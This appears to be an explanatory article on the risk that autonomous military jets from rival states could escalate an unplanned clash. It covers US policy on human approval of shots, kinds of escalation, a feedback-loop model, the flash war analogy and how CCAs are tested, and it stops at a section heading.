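# Escalation risk when autonomous combat aircraft meet

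## What is an autonomous combat aircraft, and what does escalation mean?

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed military aircraft whose software chooses some of its actions in flight, instead of following a fixed script or a remote pilot's controls. The United States, Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from jets roughly like this, and China has paraded its own. Most would fly alongside or ahead of crewed fighters, carrying sensors and weapons into places where an air force would rather not send a pilot. Rival states are building these aircraft, so two of them may one day meet over a disputed sea or border. Whether that meeting could start or widen a conflict that nobody ordered depends a good deal on how much the software is allowed to decide, and on what counts as escalation.

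### Who decides what

The differences between uncrewed aircraft that matter here are whether a person or software steers, picks the target and releases the weapon. The word "drone" is too broad to show these differences, because it covers almost anything that flies without a pilot on board.

| Kind | Who steers | Who picks the target | Who releases the weapon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A pilot on the ground | A person | A person | MQ-9 Reaper |
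| Scripted | A program written before take-off | A person, before take-off | The program, at a point fixed in advance | One-way attack drone sent to set coordinates |
| Semi-autonomous | Software, within a task that a person sets | A person | A person | YFQ-42A, YFQ-44A |
| Fully autonomous | Software | Software | Software | No combat jet in public service |

The rows describe functions, and one aircraft can move between them. The MQ-9, the US Air Force's long-serving armed drone, normally has a crew at a ground station. If the radio link drops, an aircraft of this type carries out a fixed set of pre-approved actions until contact returns. During that time it is a scripted aircraft, and its operators still know in advance what it will do.

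That certainty is lost once the aircraft carries mission autonomy software, which turns a commander's task into manoeuvres and tactics, whereas the autopilot keeps the aircraft flying. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) bases this distinction on his experience as a US Air Force test pilot, the service's first to operate the YFQ-42A, and calls the software an "agent". An autopilot holding an aircraft inside a patrol area turns where its rules require, while an agent works out its own turn, which may be a good one that the operator did not foresee.

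The YFQ-42A, from General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, from the newer defence company Anduril, are the two prototypes in the US programme for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and take high-level commands from a person. (In the designations Y marks a prototype, F a fighter and Q an uncrewed aircraft.)

Officials and journalists do not agree on what to call these aircraft. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of "autonomous fighters" in September 2026, while Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous". *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, uses "autonomous" to mean that the aircraft can follow orders and take part in complex missions without step-by-step instructions. A July 2026 analysis in Just Security argued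 that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that writers routinely fail to distinguish between semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

Distinguishing autonomous flying from autonomous shooting clears up much of the confusion. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Federation of American Scientists reproduced the wording at the time, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found it preserved in the current directive. The definition concerns targeting, not flying. Some loitering munitions, which circle until they detect a radar signal and then dive on it, already meet it, but a jet that flies an entire sortie by itself and waits for a person to name the target does not.

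### The decisions people keep

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a target that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states the current rule that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's software took in a target track, the stream of position data on another aircraft, and that an operator gave the YFQ-44A its task.

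In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapon programmes, said the tests help to show that the aircraft can run the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is compatible with the rule if the pilot decides to fire and the software then handles the mechanics, such as pointing the aircraft and timing the launch. It is harder to reconcile with the rule if the parameters can be wide, because approving a shot at one particular track seconds before launch is a different kind of decision from marking out a zone and a class of target and leaving the rest to the aircraft. The announcement sets no limit on how wide the parameters may be.

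Search's own forecast agrees with the official rule. He thinks an agent could one day control the aircraft from engine start until it returns to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". He gives his own views, not the Air Force's, but he has since moved to Air Combat Command headquarters and has read its draft operating manuals for these aircraft.

So the software flies and manoeuvres, and people choose targets and release weapons. That division is a policy, which a government can change faster than it can redesign a jet. The governing document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify when a person must act. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated version to take account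 of newer AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his memo he asks for systems that respect the chain of command, which leaves the drafters much to decide. The directive binds only the US military. An opponent's aircraft may operate under a different rule, possibly one that nobody outside that country has seen.

### Where the aircraft stand at the end of 2026

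The American programme is the best documented. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and that Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight testing that October. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft and, separately, for the mission autonomy software. The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks.

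On 14 September 2026, Meink announced a target of at least 500 of these aircraft in service by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, called that an increase over the service's recently stated plans, and added that the service wants another 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9. The Polish technology site Geekweek, in *Potężna flota dronów dla F-35 i F-47*, gives an interim goal of just over 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, which leaves about two years to add the other 350. The fiscal 2027 budget request was $2.37 billion, with $996.5 million for buying aircraft and $1.37 billion for further research and development. Few of these aircraft exist today, and Meink said that Congress and industry would have to provide more resources.

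The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft. It owns a common set of standards and interfaces, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, and any company's software that meets them should in principle run on any compliant airframe. CSIS praised the arrangement in 2024 because it keeps suppliers competing and lets the service add new modules without certifying the whole aircraft again. But it also means that two jets of identical shape may behave differently, and that one jet may behave differently after an update. Fleet counts don't capture these differences, and another country's radar operator cannot tell which program an approaching jet is running.

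Rogoway (2026) noted on 30 November, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, that Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, both comparable aircraft, had test-fired missiles before the YFQ-42A did. China showed several uncrewed combat jets at its military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. A parade is evidence of airframes at most, and doesn't show what the software can do or which decisions Chinese commanders would leave to it. This is the most important gap in public knowledge about encounters between rival aircraft, because an American jet is more likely to face a Chinese jet than a Turkish or Australian one.

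As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an encounter between autonomous combat jets from opposing states. Two governments could have kept one secret, but that is unlikely because the American aircraft are still prototypes in testing. The public record does include rehearsals by one side. For example, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that several CCAs had flown in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics.

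### Why Ukraine is a different case

Drones fight in Ukraine every day, but pilots fly most of the small attack drones by hand over a video link. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report from autumn 2026, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. That estimate shows how much drones matter, but it is little evidence of how autonomous they are. Some models have software that can track a target the pilot has already picked and steer the drone over the final stretch after jamming has cut the link. This is a narrow form of autonomy, and it lasts only seconds.

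The machines also differ. A small attack drone carries a few kilograms of explosive over a short distance and destroys itself when it reaches its target. A CCA is a jet that carries missiles able to shoot down a crewed fighter from well beyond visual range, and it is meant to return.

The setting probably matters most. When a Ukrainian interceptor drone rams a Russian one, the two countries have already been at war for years, so neither government has to decide afterwards whether a war has begun. If two patrolling jets clashed over a contested sea in peacetime, their governments would have to make that decision. We can therefore learn a good deal from Ukraine about how software copes with jamming, but not much about the politics of a first clash.

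### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. There is no fixed scale for judging this, so an act that one government considers routine can be escalation if the other sees it as a significant step up. Strategists usually classify escalation by what the side that took the step intended.

In *deliberate escalation*, the simplest kind, a commander intentionally raises the pressure, knowing the other side will notice. Suppose a state has lost patience with surveillance flights near its coast and orders its uncrewed jets to shoot down the next aircraft. Software may fly the interception, but a human chose to escalate, just as if the jets had pilots.

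*Inadvertent escalation* happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other side to treat the action as escalation. Suppose a commander sends four armed CCAs ahead of a crewed patrol to protect the crews. The defenders, who have only ever met single unarmed drones in that area, see a formation of missile carriers heading for them and think an attack has begun. The aircraft did what the commander intended, but the commander misjudged how the defenders would interpret it.

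*Accidental escalation* comes from an action that nobody with authority intended, such as one caused by a malfunction or a misidentified target. For example, a jet's software might label a neutral patrol aircraft as a hostile fighter, and an operator who trusts the label might approve the shot without intending to attack a neutral aircraft.

Aircraft that choose their own manoeuvres make it somewhat harder to separate inadvertent from accidental escalation. Search's central point is that an agent's behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". For example, a commander might order a patrol, and the agent might pick an efficient turn that points the aircraft's nose and radar at a foreign jet. The commander intended the patrol but not the turn that gave offence, so this is accidental on the definitions above, even though an engineer reviewing the flight data would find no fault to repair.

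US policy has a related term, *unintended engagement*, which means the use of force against a person or object that the human commander did not mean to attack. One stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 is to minimise the failures that lead to such engagements, and the 2012 version listed possible causes, including human error, software coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Unintended engagements only partly overlap with escalation. A missile that hits an empty patch of sea may not escalate anything, and the four CCAs in the example above could cause a crisis before anyone fires. Because no weapon has failed in the second case, guidelines against weapon failures do not cover it.

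### Loops and rules of engagement

A person *in the loop* of an automated weapon must approve each attack, while a person *on the loop* watches and can stop an attack. If the operator is busy or the link fails, the weapon holds fire by default with a person in the loop and fires by default with a person on the loop.

An operator can be in the loop for one task and on the loop for another at the same time. Under the Air Force's stated rule, the person commanding a CCA is in the loop for firing missiles. That person is on the loop for flying, since the software turns, climbs and closes the distance unless someone intervenes. Control of the flying may matter nearly as much for escalation as control of the missile, because a foreign pilot or air defence crew reacts to what an aircraft does, and the software can turn abruptly towards them without anyone's approval.

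Rules of engagement are the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. They might forbid firing outside a certain area, or permit it only in response to an attack. Under US policy, as the Department of Defense summarised it in 2023, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must follow these rules and the law of war. The rules are orders to people, and some are much easier to translate into software than others. A boundary can be written as a set of coordinates. Hostile intent, which permits US forces to fire in self-defence, is harder to encode because a pilot infers it from another aircraft's closing speed, a radar lock, an unanswered radio call and information from the morning briefing.

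## How could a meeting between two autonomous aircraft escalate?

Suppose that State A and State B are at peace but claim the same stretch of sea, and each has an armed uncrewed jet on patrol there. Software flies A's jet, and a person approves every shot. The US Air Force says its own Collaborative Combat Aircraft will work this way, although wider US policy doesn't require human approval of every shot for every weapon. A's commanders don't know what rule B's jet follows. Neither country has tested its software against the other's, because neither has a copy of the other's. No real meeting of this kind is on record, so anyone judging the risk has to reason through the steps and then look elsewhere for evidence that the reasoning holds.

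### From first detection to the commander's desk

The encounter begins when one jet's sensors detect the other. If both fly straight at each other at 250 metres a second, the gap shrinks by half a kilometre every second. A jet that detects the other at 60 kilometres has two minutes before they meet. If jamming, for example, delays detection until 15 kilometres, it has 30 seconds. A jet that switches on its radar to get a better look also emits a signal that the other jet's receivers can pick up, so the two may start reacting to each other before either has identified the other.

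The software then has to classify the contact, for instance by comparing its radar return and emissions with stored examples of known aircraft. Good examples will be scarcest for a rival's newest jets, and the rival has reasons to keep them scarce. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) warns that states may step up deception so that opponents cannot trust the data their weapons depend on. In 2003, misclassification contributed to a US Patriot battery shooting down a British jet. Even a correct classification leaves much unresolved, because it identifies the airframe but not the software flying it.

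Intent is even harder to judge. Suppose an attacker is ten times as likely as a routine patrol to point its nose at A's jet. If one contact in a thousand is an attacker, that turn raises the probability of an attack to about 1%. If A's developers trained the software on simulated fights in which half of all contacts attack, and nobody corrected for this, the same turn raises the software's estimate to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but developers who want a jet to fight well have to train it on many fights. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes a crisis game the think tank ran in 2023, uses similar reasoning to conclude that software trained on past events should rarely predict a war, because wars are rare. That is plausible for a warning system trained on the historical record, but less so for a fighter trained in simulated combat.

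A human pilot can also work with vague orders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell people they may "use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war", and trust them to work out what that means in the situation. Scharre doubts that software would grasp the consequences in the same way, but says it might.

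Next, A's software picks a manoeuvre. Sound tactics would keep B's jet within A's radar coverage and stop it from getting behind, and turning towards it helps with both. The software has no penalty for looking aggressive unless somebody has found out what looks aggressive to B and a designer has added one. This is the "correct and unexpected" turn that Search described from the test range, except that here a second machine reacts to it.

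B's software now has to interpret A's turn. Pilots from hostile air forces share some conventions, such as rocking their wings or calling on an emergency radio frequency, and a pilot who is unsure can hang back and look. Two programs that rival teams wrote in secret share only the conventions their designers happened to build in. B's software may therefore treat A's precaution as the start of an attack and take a precaution of its own, which A's software then treats as evidence of hostility. This could happen even if both programs had passed every test their owners set. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) considered this the greatest risk of military AI, because the interactions between deployed systems would be "extremely complex, impossible to model". "Impossible" may be too strong, since engineers routinely model interactions between programs they own, but here each side owns only one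 of the two programs.

At this point A's rule requires a person to decide whether to fire. The operator's screen shows a contact that is hostile, closing and tracking A's jet, and the operator has perhaps half a minute. The operator's ability to refuse is a real safeguard, but each item on the screen comes from an earlier step, and the display may not show how uncertain that step was. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law makes a related point about software that recommends targets. US policy requires human judgment, but combat may not leave time for much deliberation. B's jet may not need human approval at all. Scharre notes that warships have carried defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, and a government could decide to give an expensive jet the same protection.

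Finally, A may not be able to find out what happened. If jamming cut the link before B's jet shot down A's, A's commanders may know only that they have lost contact with their aircraft. A paper in The Forge, which Australia's defence department publishes, argues that people are more likely to mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack in a tense period. B might blame a software error, but a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. To prove its claim, B would have to hand over the software and flight data that it least wants A to see.

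The damage may also spread beyond the first two aircraft. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that people in the same situation make different mistakes, whereas a whole fleet can fail in the same way at the same time. If A and B patrol near each other in five places, the pairing that caused the first clash also exists in the other four. If clashes occurred in all five places in one afternoon, they would look planned to either government.

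### A model of two sides answering each other

A simple model shows when such an exchange grows and when it fades. Suppose that A answers B's last action with one that is *a* times as intense, and B answers A's with one that is *b* times as intense, where "intensity" loosely means how close, fast and threatening the behaviour is. Each round trip multiplies the intensity by *ab*, so after *n* round trips it is (*ab*)ⁿ times its starting level. The exchange grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if *ab* is below 1. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has published measurements of this kind for real aircraft.

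Take *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.1, so that each side overreacts slightly. The product is 1.32. At two seconds a round trip, the exchange develops like this:

| Round trips | Seconds elapsed | Level, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 15 | 30 | 64 |

The level passes ten times its starting value on the ninth round trip, though no single action by either side would look extreme. A person who needs 30 seconds to understand the situation and act would intervene only after the fifteenth round trip, when the level is about 64 times as high as at the start.

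Because only the product matters, one restrained side can be enough to prevent escalation. If A responds at 1.2 and B at 0.8 instead of 1.1, the product is 0.96 and the exchange fades. For the same reason, testing an aircraft against a copy of itself can mislead its engineers. Suppose A's engineers measure *a* at 0.95 and test their software this way. The product is about 0.90, so every simulated encounter calms down and they approve the aircraft. When it meets B's jet at 1.1, the product is 1.045 and the exchange grows. Because the product is only slightly above 1, the exchange hasn't quite doubled after 30 seconds, and the operator would still arrive in time.

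Requiring a person to approve each of A's responses would slow the exchange for both sides. If approval took 30 seconds, there would be one round trip in roughly half a minute instead of fifteen. If each round trip multiplies the level by 1.32, the level would reach 1.32 in that time instead of 64. This only works if B's software waits for A's next action. If it responds instead to the shrinking distance between the aircraft, A's delay would not slow B down, and A may lose its jet.

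An operator who arrives in time may still not understand what is going on. The CNAS report illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the initial failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that someone had left a cooling valve closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. Scharre borrows the term *tight coupling* for systems in which a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Two jets that respond to each other within seconds are tightly coupled, even though nobody designed them as one system. The comparison is imperfect because a power station has far more parts than a meeting of two aircraft, but the plant's operators had manuals for the whole system, while an aircraft's operator would lack them for the opposing aircraft.

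### What stops the growth

Constant multipliers are the least realistic part of the model, because real aircraft run out of means to escalate. A jet carries only a few missiles and enough fuel for a limited time at high speed. Turns and missile flights also take time. At six degrees a second, a quarter turn takes 15 seconds, and a missile that averages one kilometre a second takes 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. A two-second round trip is plausible for switching radar modes or deciding to launch, but much too short for a full cycle of shots and hits.

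These limits cap the size of the clash more reliably than they give people time to stop it. Suppose fuel, missiles and distance hold the level to 16 times its starting point. If each round trip multiplies the level by 1.32, the exchange reaches that ceiling on the tenth trip, after 20 seconds, which is ten seconds before the operator can intervene. A small supply of missiles may even encourage early shooting, since a jet that waits may lose every missile it carries.

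Once the aircraft on the scene have fired or left, somebody has to send more for the fight to continue. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which nobody has to, because leaders show toughness by writing ever stricter border policies directly into fleets of millions of drones. Each violation sets off a deeper counter-violation, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. In terms of the model, both multipliers stay above 1 and nothing runs out. The scenario depends on having millions of drones and no human decision to send them, and no air force is close to that today.

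### The flash war argument and the market crash behind it

Scharre has made the best-known argument that automated systems could exchange force too quickly for people to intervene, a hypothesised event called a flash war. Faster reactions win fights, so militaries automate them, and each side's speed puts pressure on the other to automate more. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made bad decisions but made them faster. When both sides have taken people out of the fast decisions, their systems will interact in ways that neither side could test beforehand, and nobody can pause the fighting if it escalates.

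In the 80,000 Hours interview, he places this "several decades from now", with swarms of thousands of drones along an entire front and human commanders giving general directions like coaches on the sideline. An encounter between two jets over a disputed sea is a far smaller case, and his argument applies directly only to its first few seconds.

His evidence comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). According to the report's summary, as reproduced on the blog Can Turtles Fly (*Flash Crash report released*, 2010), the major indices were already more than 4% below the previous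 day's close when they dropped a further 5–6% in minutes. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds on the market fell by 5%, 10% or even 15% before recovering. Defense One (2015), in an early military use of the comparison, reported that the Dow lost nearly 10% in minutes, but that figure seems to include the slow decline before the crash.

A large but ordinary trade triggered the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of future on the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton put their value at over $4 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and completed the order within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

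Too few buyers were available, so high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, began passing the contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for 14 of the worst seconds. The high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Volume was high because the same contracts kept changing hands, and the selling program set its pace by volume. Two sets of rules, each reasonable, had formed a loop, as in the model above.

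Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced some people in the business, and Chilton himself wrote that there was "no one culprit". He noted that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. The military case is similar in this respect, since two jets that react badly to each other would do the most harm during a crisis.

Two differences from the stock market make the military case worse. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre noted that regulators have installed circuit breakers that suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have none. An exchange can suspend trading because it runs the system through which the trades pass, but no comparable authority stands between two hostile air forces. The damage is also harder to reverse, since a destroyed aircraft cannot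 be restored the way share prices recovered that same afternoon.

Other differences make the military case milder. Traders can pass the same contract back and forth without end, but a jet can fire each missile only once. A market crash is complete once prices have fallen, whereas a clash between aircraft becomes a war only if governments take further steps, which happens over hours or days. The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated systems can quickly produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it isn't evidence about how political leaders would then respond. Later writers often overlook this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, moves from flash crashes to hypothetical systems for automated missile retaliation without explaining why a state would build them that way.

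### The case that leaders would stop it

The sceptics' strongest argument is that a full flash war requires four conditions. Both sides must let their machines fire without human approval, both machines must overreact, enough weapons must be within reach to keep the exchange going, and leaders must then choose to send more. Each condition is possible, but governments have strong reasons to prevent most of them.

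*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes two of these reasons. Leaders don't like to limit their own choices about escalation, and militaries want systems that work, which rules out a jet that starts fights at random. The US military has already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate for critical systems. But the article is mainly about nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm. A government could easily be stricter about a nuclear launch than about an uncrewed patrol jet with two conventional missiles. The article also acknowledges that both sides lack evidence.

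*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a paper by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is the most direct reply to the fear of an accidental war. According to a summary by RAND, their employer, AI could shift the balance of power, tempt a worried state into preventive war, make aggression easier, destabilise societies, take unintended military actions, or give leaders bad advice. A clash between two patrol jets is an example of the fifth. The paper concludes that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management procedures add further protection. This argument is persuasive about major war, but less reassuring about the clash itself or a few weeks of limited fighting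 afterwards, because neither would count as a major war.

CSIS said that earlier claims about flash wars rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games and had never been tested, so it ran an experiment. Its 2023 game put 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, in charge of a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening an ally. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups that differed only in whether they knew how capable the rival's AI was. In the opening crisis, there was no statistically significant difference between the responses the two groups chose, and over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

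That complaint is fair, but the game didn't test those claims either. It varied what players knew about a rival's AI. No machine in it reacted to another, and the organisers had fixed the rival's moves in advance, so no feedback loop could form. With 29 players, the game could also have missed anything short of a large effect. It supports the narrower claim that experienced people in a slow crisis keep looking for ways out, whether or not they know what algorithms the other side has.

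In February 2018, according to The Forge, an Iranian drone flew into Israeli airspace from Syria and Israel shot it down. Israel then struck the airbase the drone had come from, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention ended the cycle. The Forge treats the case as escalation that ran out of control. But Israeli leaders chose to launch the first raid, Russia had time to step in, and no wider war followed. If software had made the decisions between the first shot and the loss of the F-16, Russia might not have been able to reach anyone who could intervene before that sequence was over.

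Some sceptics think the danger lies elsewhere, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* indicates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races don't reliably lead to war, and cites Scharre himself as saying that military AI competition doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. It calls the effect on great-power war "genuinely open".

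Scharre worries about losing control of a fight, and the RAND researchers doubt that this would lead to a major war. Both could be right, because two jets could start a clash that nobody ordered and their governments could then end it. Their ability to end it would depend a good deal on whether each government could work out what happened and believe the other's explanation. That in turn depends on how much each side knew about the other's aircraft beforehand.

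### Crews against machines, and machines against machines

Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, built a framework around that kind of knowledge in Joint Force Quarterly, a journal of the National Defense University. He considers crewed forces approaching a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that will attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. He distinguishes four cases, based on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has conveyed this to the attacker. The last column of the table extends them to an approaching aircraft that is also autonomous, which he doesn't work through.

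| Case | Predictable? | Clearly signalled? | A crew approaches | An autonomous aircraft approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire deterrence | Yes | Yes | The crew knows the line and can turn back | It turns back if its owners programmed the line before take-off |
| Tripwire bluff | No | Yes | The crew stays away while it believes the claim | It keeps to the programmed line, but the blockade may fire anyway |
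| Single-side uncertainty | Yes | No | The crew has to guess, and can slow down or ask for orders | It may cross a line that is missing from its data |
| Brinkmanship deterrence | No | No | Neither side knows what will happen, and fear may make the crew cautious | Neither side knows what will happen, and fear can affect only the people who sent it |

Sacks considers the first case the most stable, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if someone crosses it. In the other three, a crew can help by noticing that something is odd, radioing for instructions, or turning round out of fear. An autonomous aircraft can do these things only if its designers foresaw the need. A RAND wargame in 2020 also raised doubts about how well machines understand signals. But an encounter without crews puts no pilots' lives at risk, which may make it easier for governments to back down afterwards.

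Predictability is also harder to establish when there are two machines. In Sacks's blockade, the defender can test its own weapons to find out how they behave. But two programs that are each predictable alone can react to each other and produce a result that neither owner expected. The engineers who measured 0.95 for their program would discover this when it met the one with 1.1. Sacks acknowledges that signalling becomes more complex once machines have to interpret signals from other machines, and leaves that case to further research.

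His remedy is to test more openly, so that an opponent can see how the weapons behave. He admits that secrecy can be useful, since an opponent that knows exactly how an aircraft will react can plan around it. He cites the claim, in a 2013 text from China's Academy of Military Science, that uncertainty strengthens deterrence. An air force that follows this reasoning will want its jets to be predictable only to its own commanders, and therefore unpredictable to a rival's software.

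## How do air forces test an aircraft that chooses its own actions?

A conventional flight test compares an aircraft's behaviour with a prediction. At a given speed and stick input, the jet should roll at a given rate, and if it doesn't, the engineers look for the fault. Mission autonomy software is harder to test this way because several turns may be acceptable responses to the same order, and nobody has specified in advance which one the software should pick. Testers have to put the aircraft through many situations and judge how often it responds acceptably. Most of the public evidence on how they do this is American. It is fairly good evidence that the aircraft can follow orders, but it includes very little on how they would behave towards a rival's aircraft.

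### Who runs the tests

Two US Air Force commands share the testing. Air Force Materiel Command develops and buys aircraft, and its test wings do developmental testing, which checks whether an aircraft works as its designers intended. Air Combat Command prepares fighter units for war, so it focuses mainly on whether an ordinary crew can use the aircraft in a fight.

The 412th Test Wing, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, belongs to Materiel Command and has worked on several of the prototype flights. The 40th Flight Test Squadron, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, tests autonomy software on two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets with roughly the same size and layout as a CCA.

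Crews in Air Combat Command's Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, work out tactics and procedures in simulators, then fly real aircraft to check the simulator results. The unit was a smaller detachment for two years before the 53rd Wing activated it as the equivalent of a squadron on 5 June 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* (2025).

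Usually a test wing finishes much of its work before operational crews get the aircraft. For the CCA, officials combined the two commands' authorities so that EOU crews could fly prototypes early. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, said this lets the service "trade operational risk with acquisition risk in real-time". He added that an "85% solution" today is infinitely better than a complete one that never arrives. The 85% refers to how finished the aircraft is, not to its reliability. But a programme that deliberately accepts unfinished aircraft will probably find rare faults late, and those are the faults that matter most in an encounter with a foreign jet.

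### From simulators to stand-in aircraft

Software can fly thousands of simulated encounters in the time a real jet needs for one, and a simulated crash costs nothing. Simulators also let crews practise in private. DVIDS's *The limit does not exist* describes Virtual Black Flag, a US exercise in March 2026 in which crews used simulators to practise jamming and electronic attacks that they would rather not reveal in real flights. Organisers planned to try the same tactics in real aircraft in September. The account doesn't mention CCAs, but the EOU uses the same facility, the Virtual Warfare Center.

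The next step is to put the software on a stand-in aircraft, or surrogate. At the AIAA AVIATION Forum 2026, an aerospace conference in San Diego, Major Trent McMullen said the 40th Flight Test Squadron had done this with its XQ-58s. According to Aerospace America, the squadron began with navigation and safety checks, then flew one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range using several kinds of agent.

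The simplest agents followed scripts, in which an engineer writes rules such as "if the contact comes within this distance, turn away". The most advanced used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network adjusts itself over many simulated fights to earn a higher score. An engineer can read a script to find out why the aircraft turned. A learned agent has no such rules, so the engineer has to infer its habits from what it does. Flying both kinds on the same aircraft gives testers a familiar baseline for judging the learned agents. The squadron has not published how often either kind succeeded.

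The latest step McMullen described was a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range, in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s under autonomous control. It mainly tested how much a pilot can keep track of while flying one aircraft and directing others. The team then recommended how a cockpit display should show the software's current and planned actions. Even the learned agents had to request permission before each simulated shot. McMullen said that creating the agents had been easier than connecting them to old hardware and data links that were not designed for autonomy.

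The MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet from General Atomics, has been another surrogate. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that a February 2025 trial mainly checked that the autonomy software could communicate with the aircraft through the government's standard interfaces, and that a later trial produced the first simulated air-to-air kill. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that by February 2026 an F-22 pilot was directing an MQ-20 through manoeuvres, patrols and simulated engagements.

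The US Navy has run a test that was closer to a meeting between opposing aircraft. On 11 December 2025, it flew two BQM-177A jet-powered target drones over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, controlled by Shield AI's mission autonomy software, Hivemind. A virtual F/A-18 led the drones against two simulated aircraft, according to Southern Maryland News Net. In exercises that mix real and simulated aircraft, computers send the real aircraft the positions of the simulated ones, and the software responds as if they were real.

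The virtual F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend set patrol areas. When the simulated opponents tried to enter those areas, the drones "responded according to their mission tasking". The Navy published nothing else about the outcome, including how close the aircraft came, how many runs it flew and whether the opponents changed their behaviour in reply. The last omission matters most here, because an opponent on a fixed path can't take part in a feedback loop.

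### The prototypes take over

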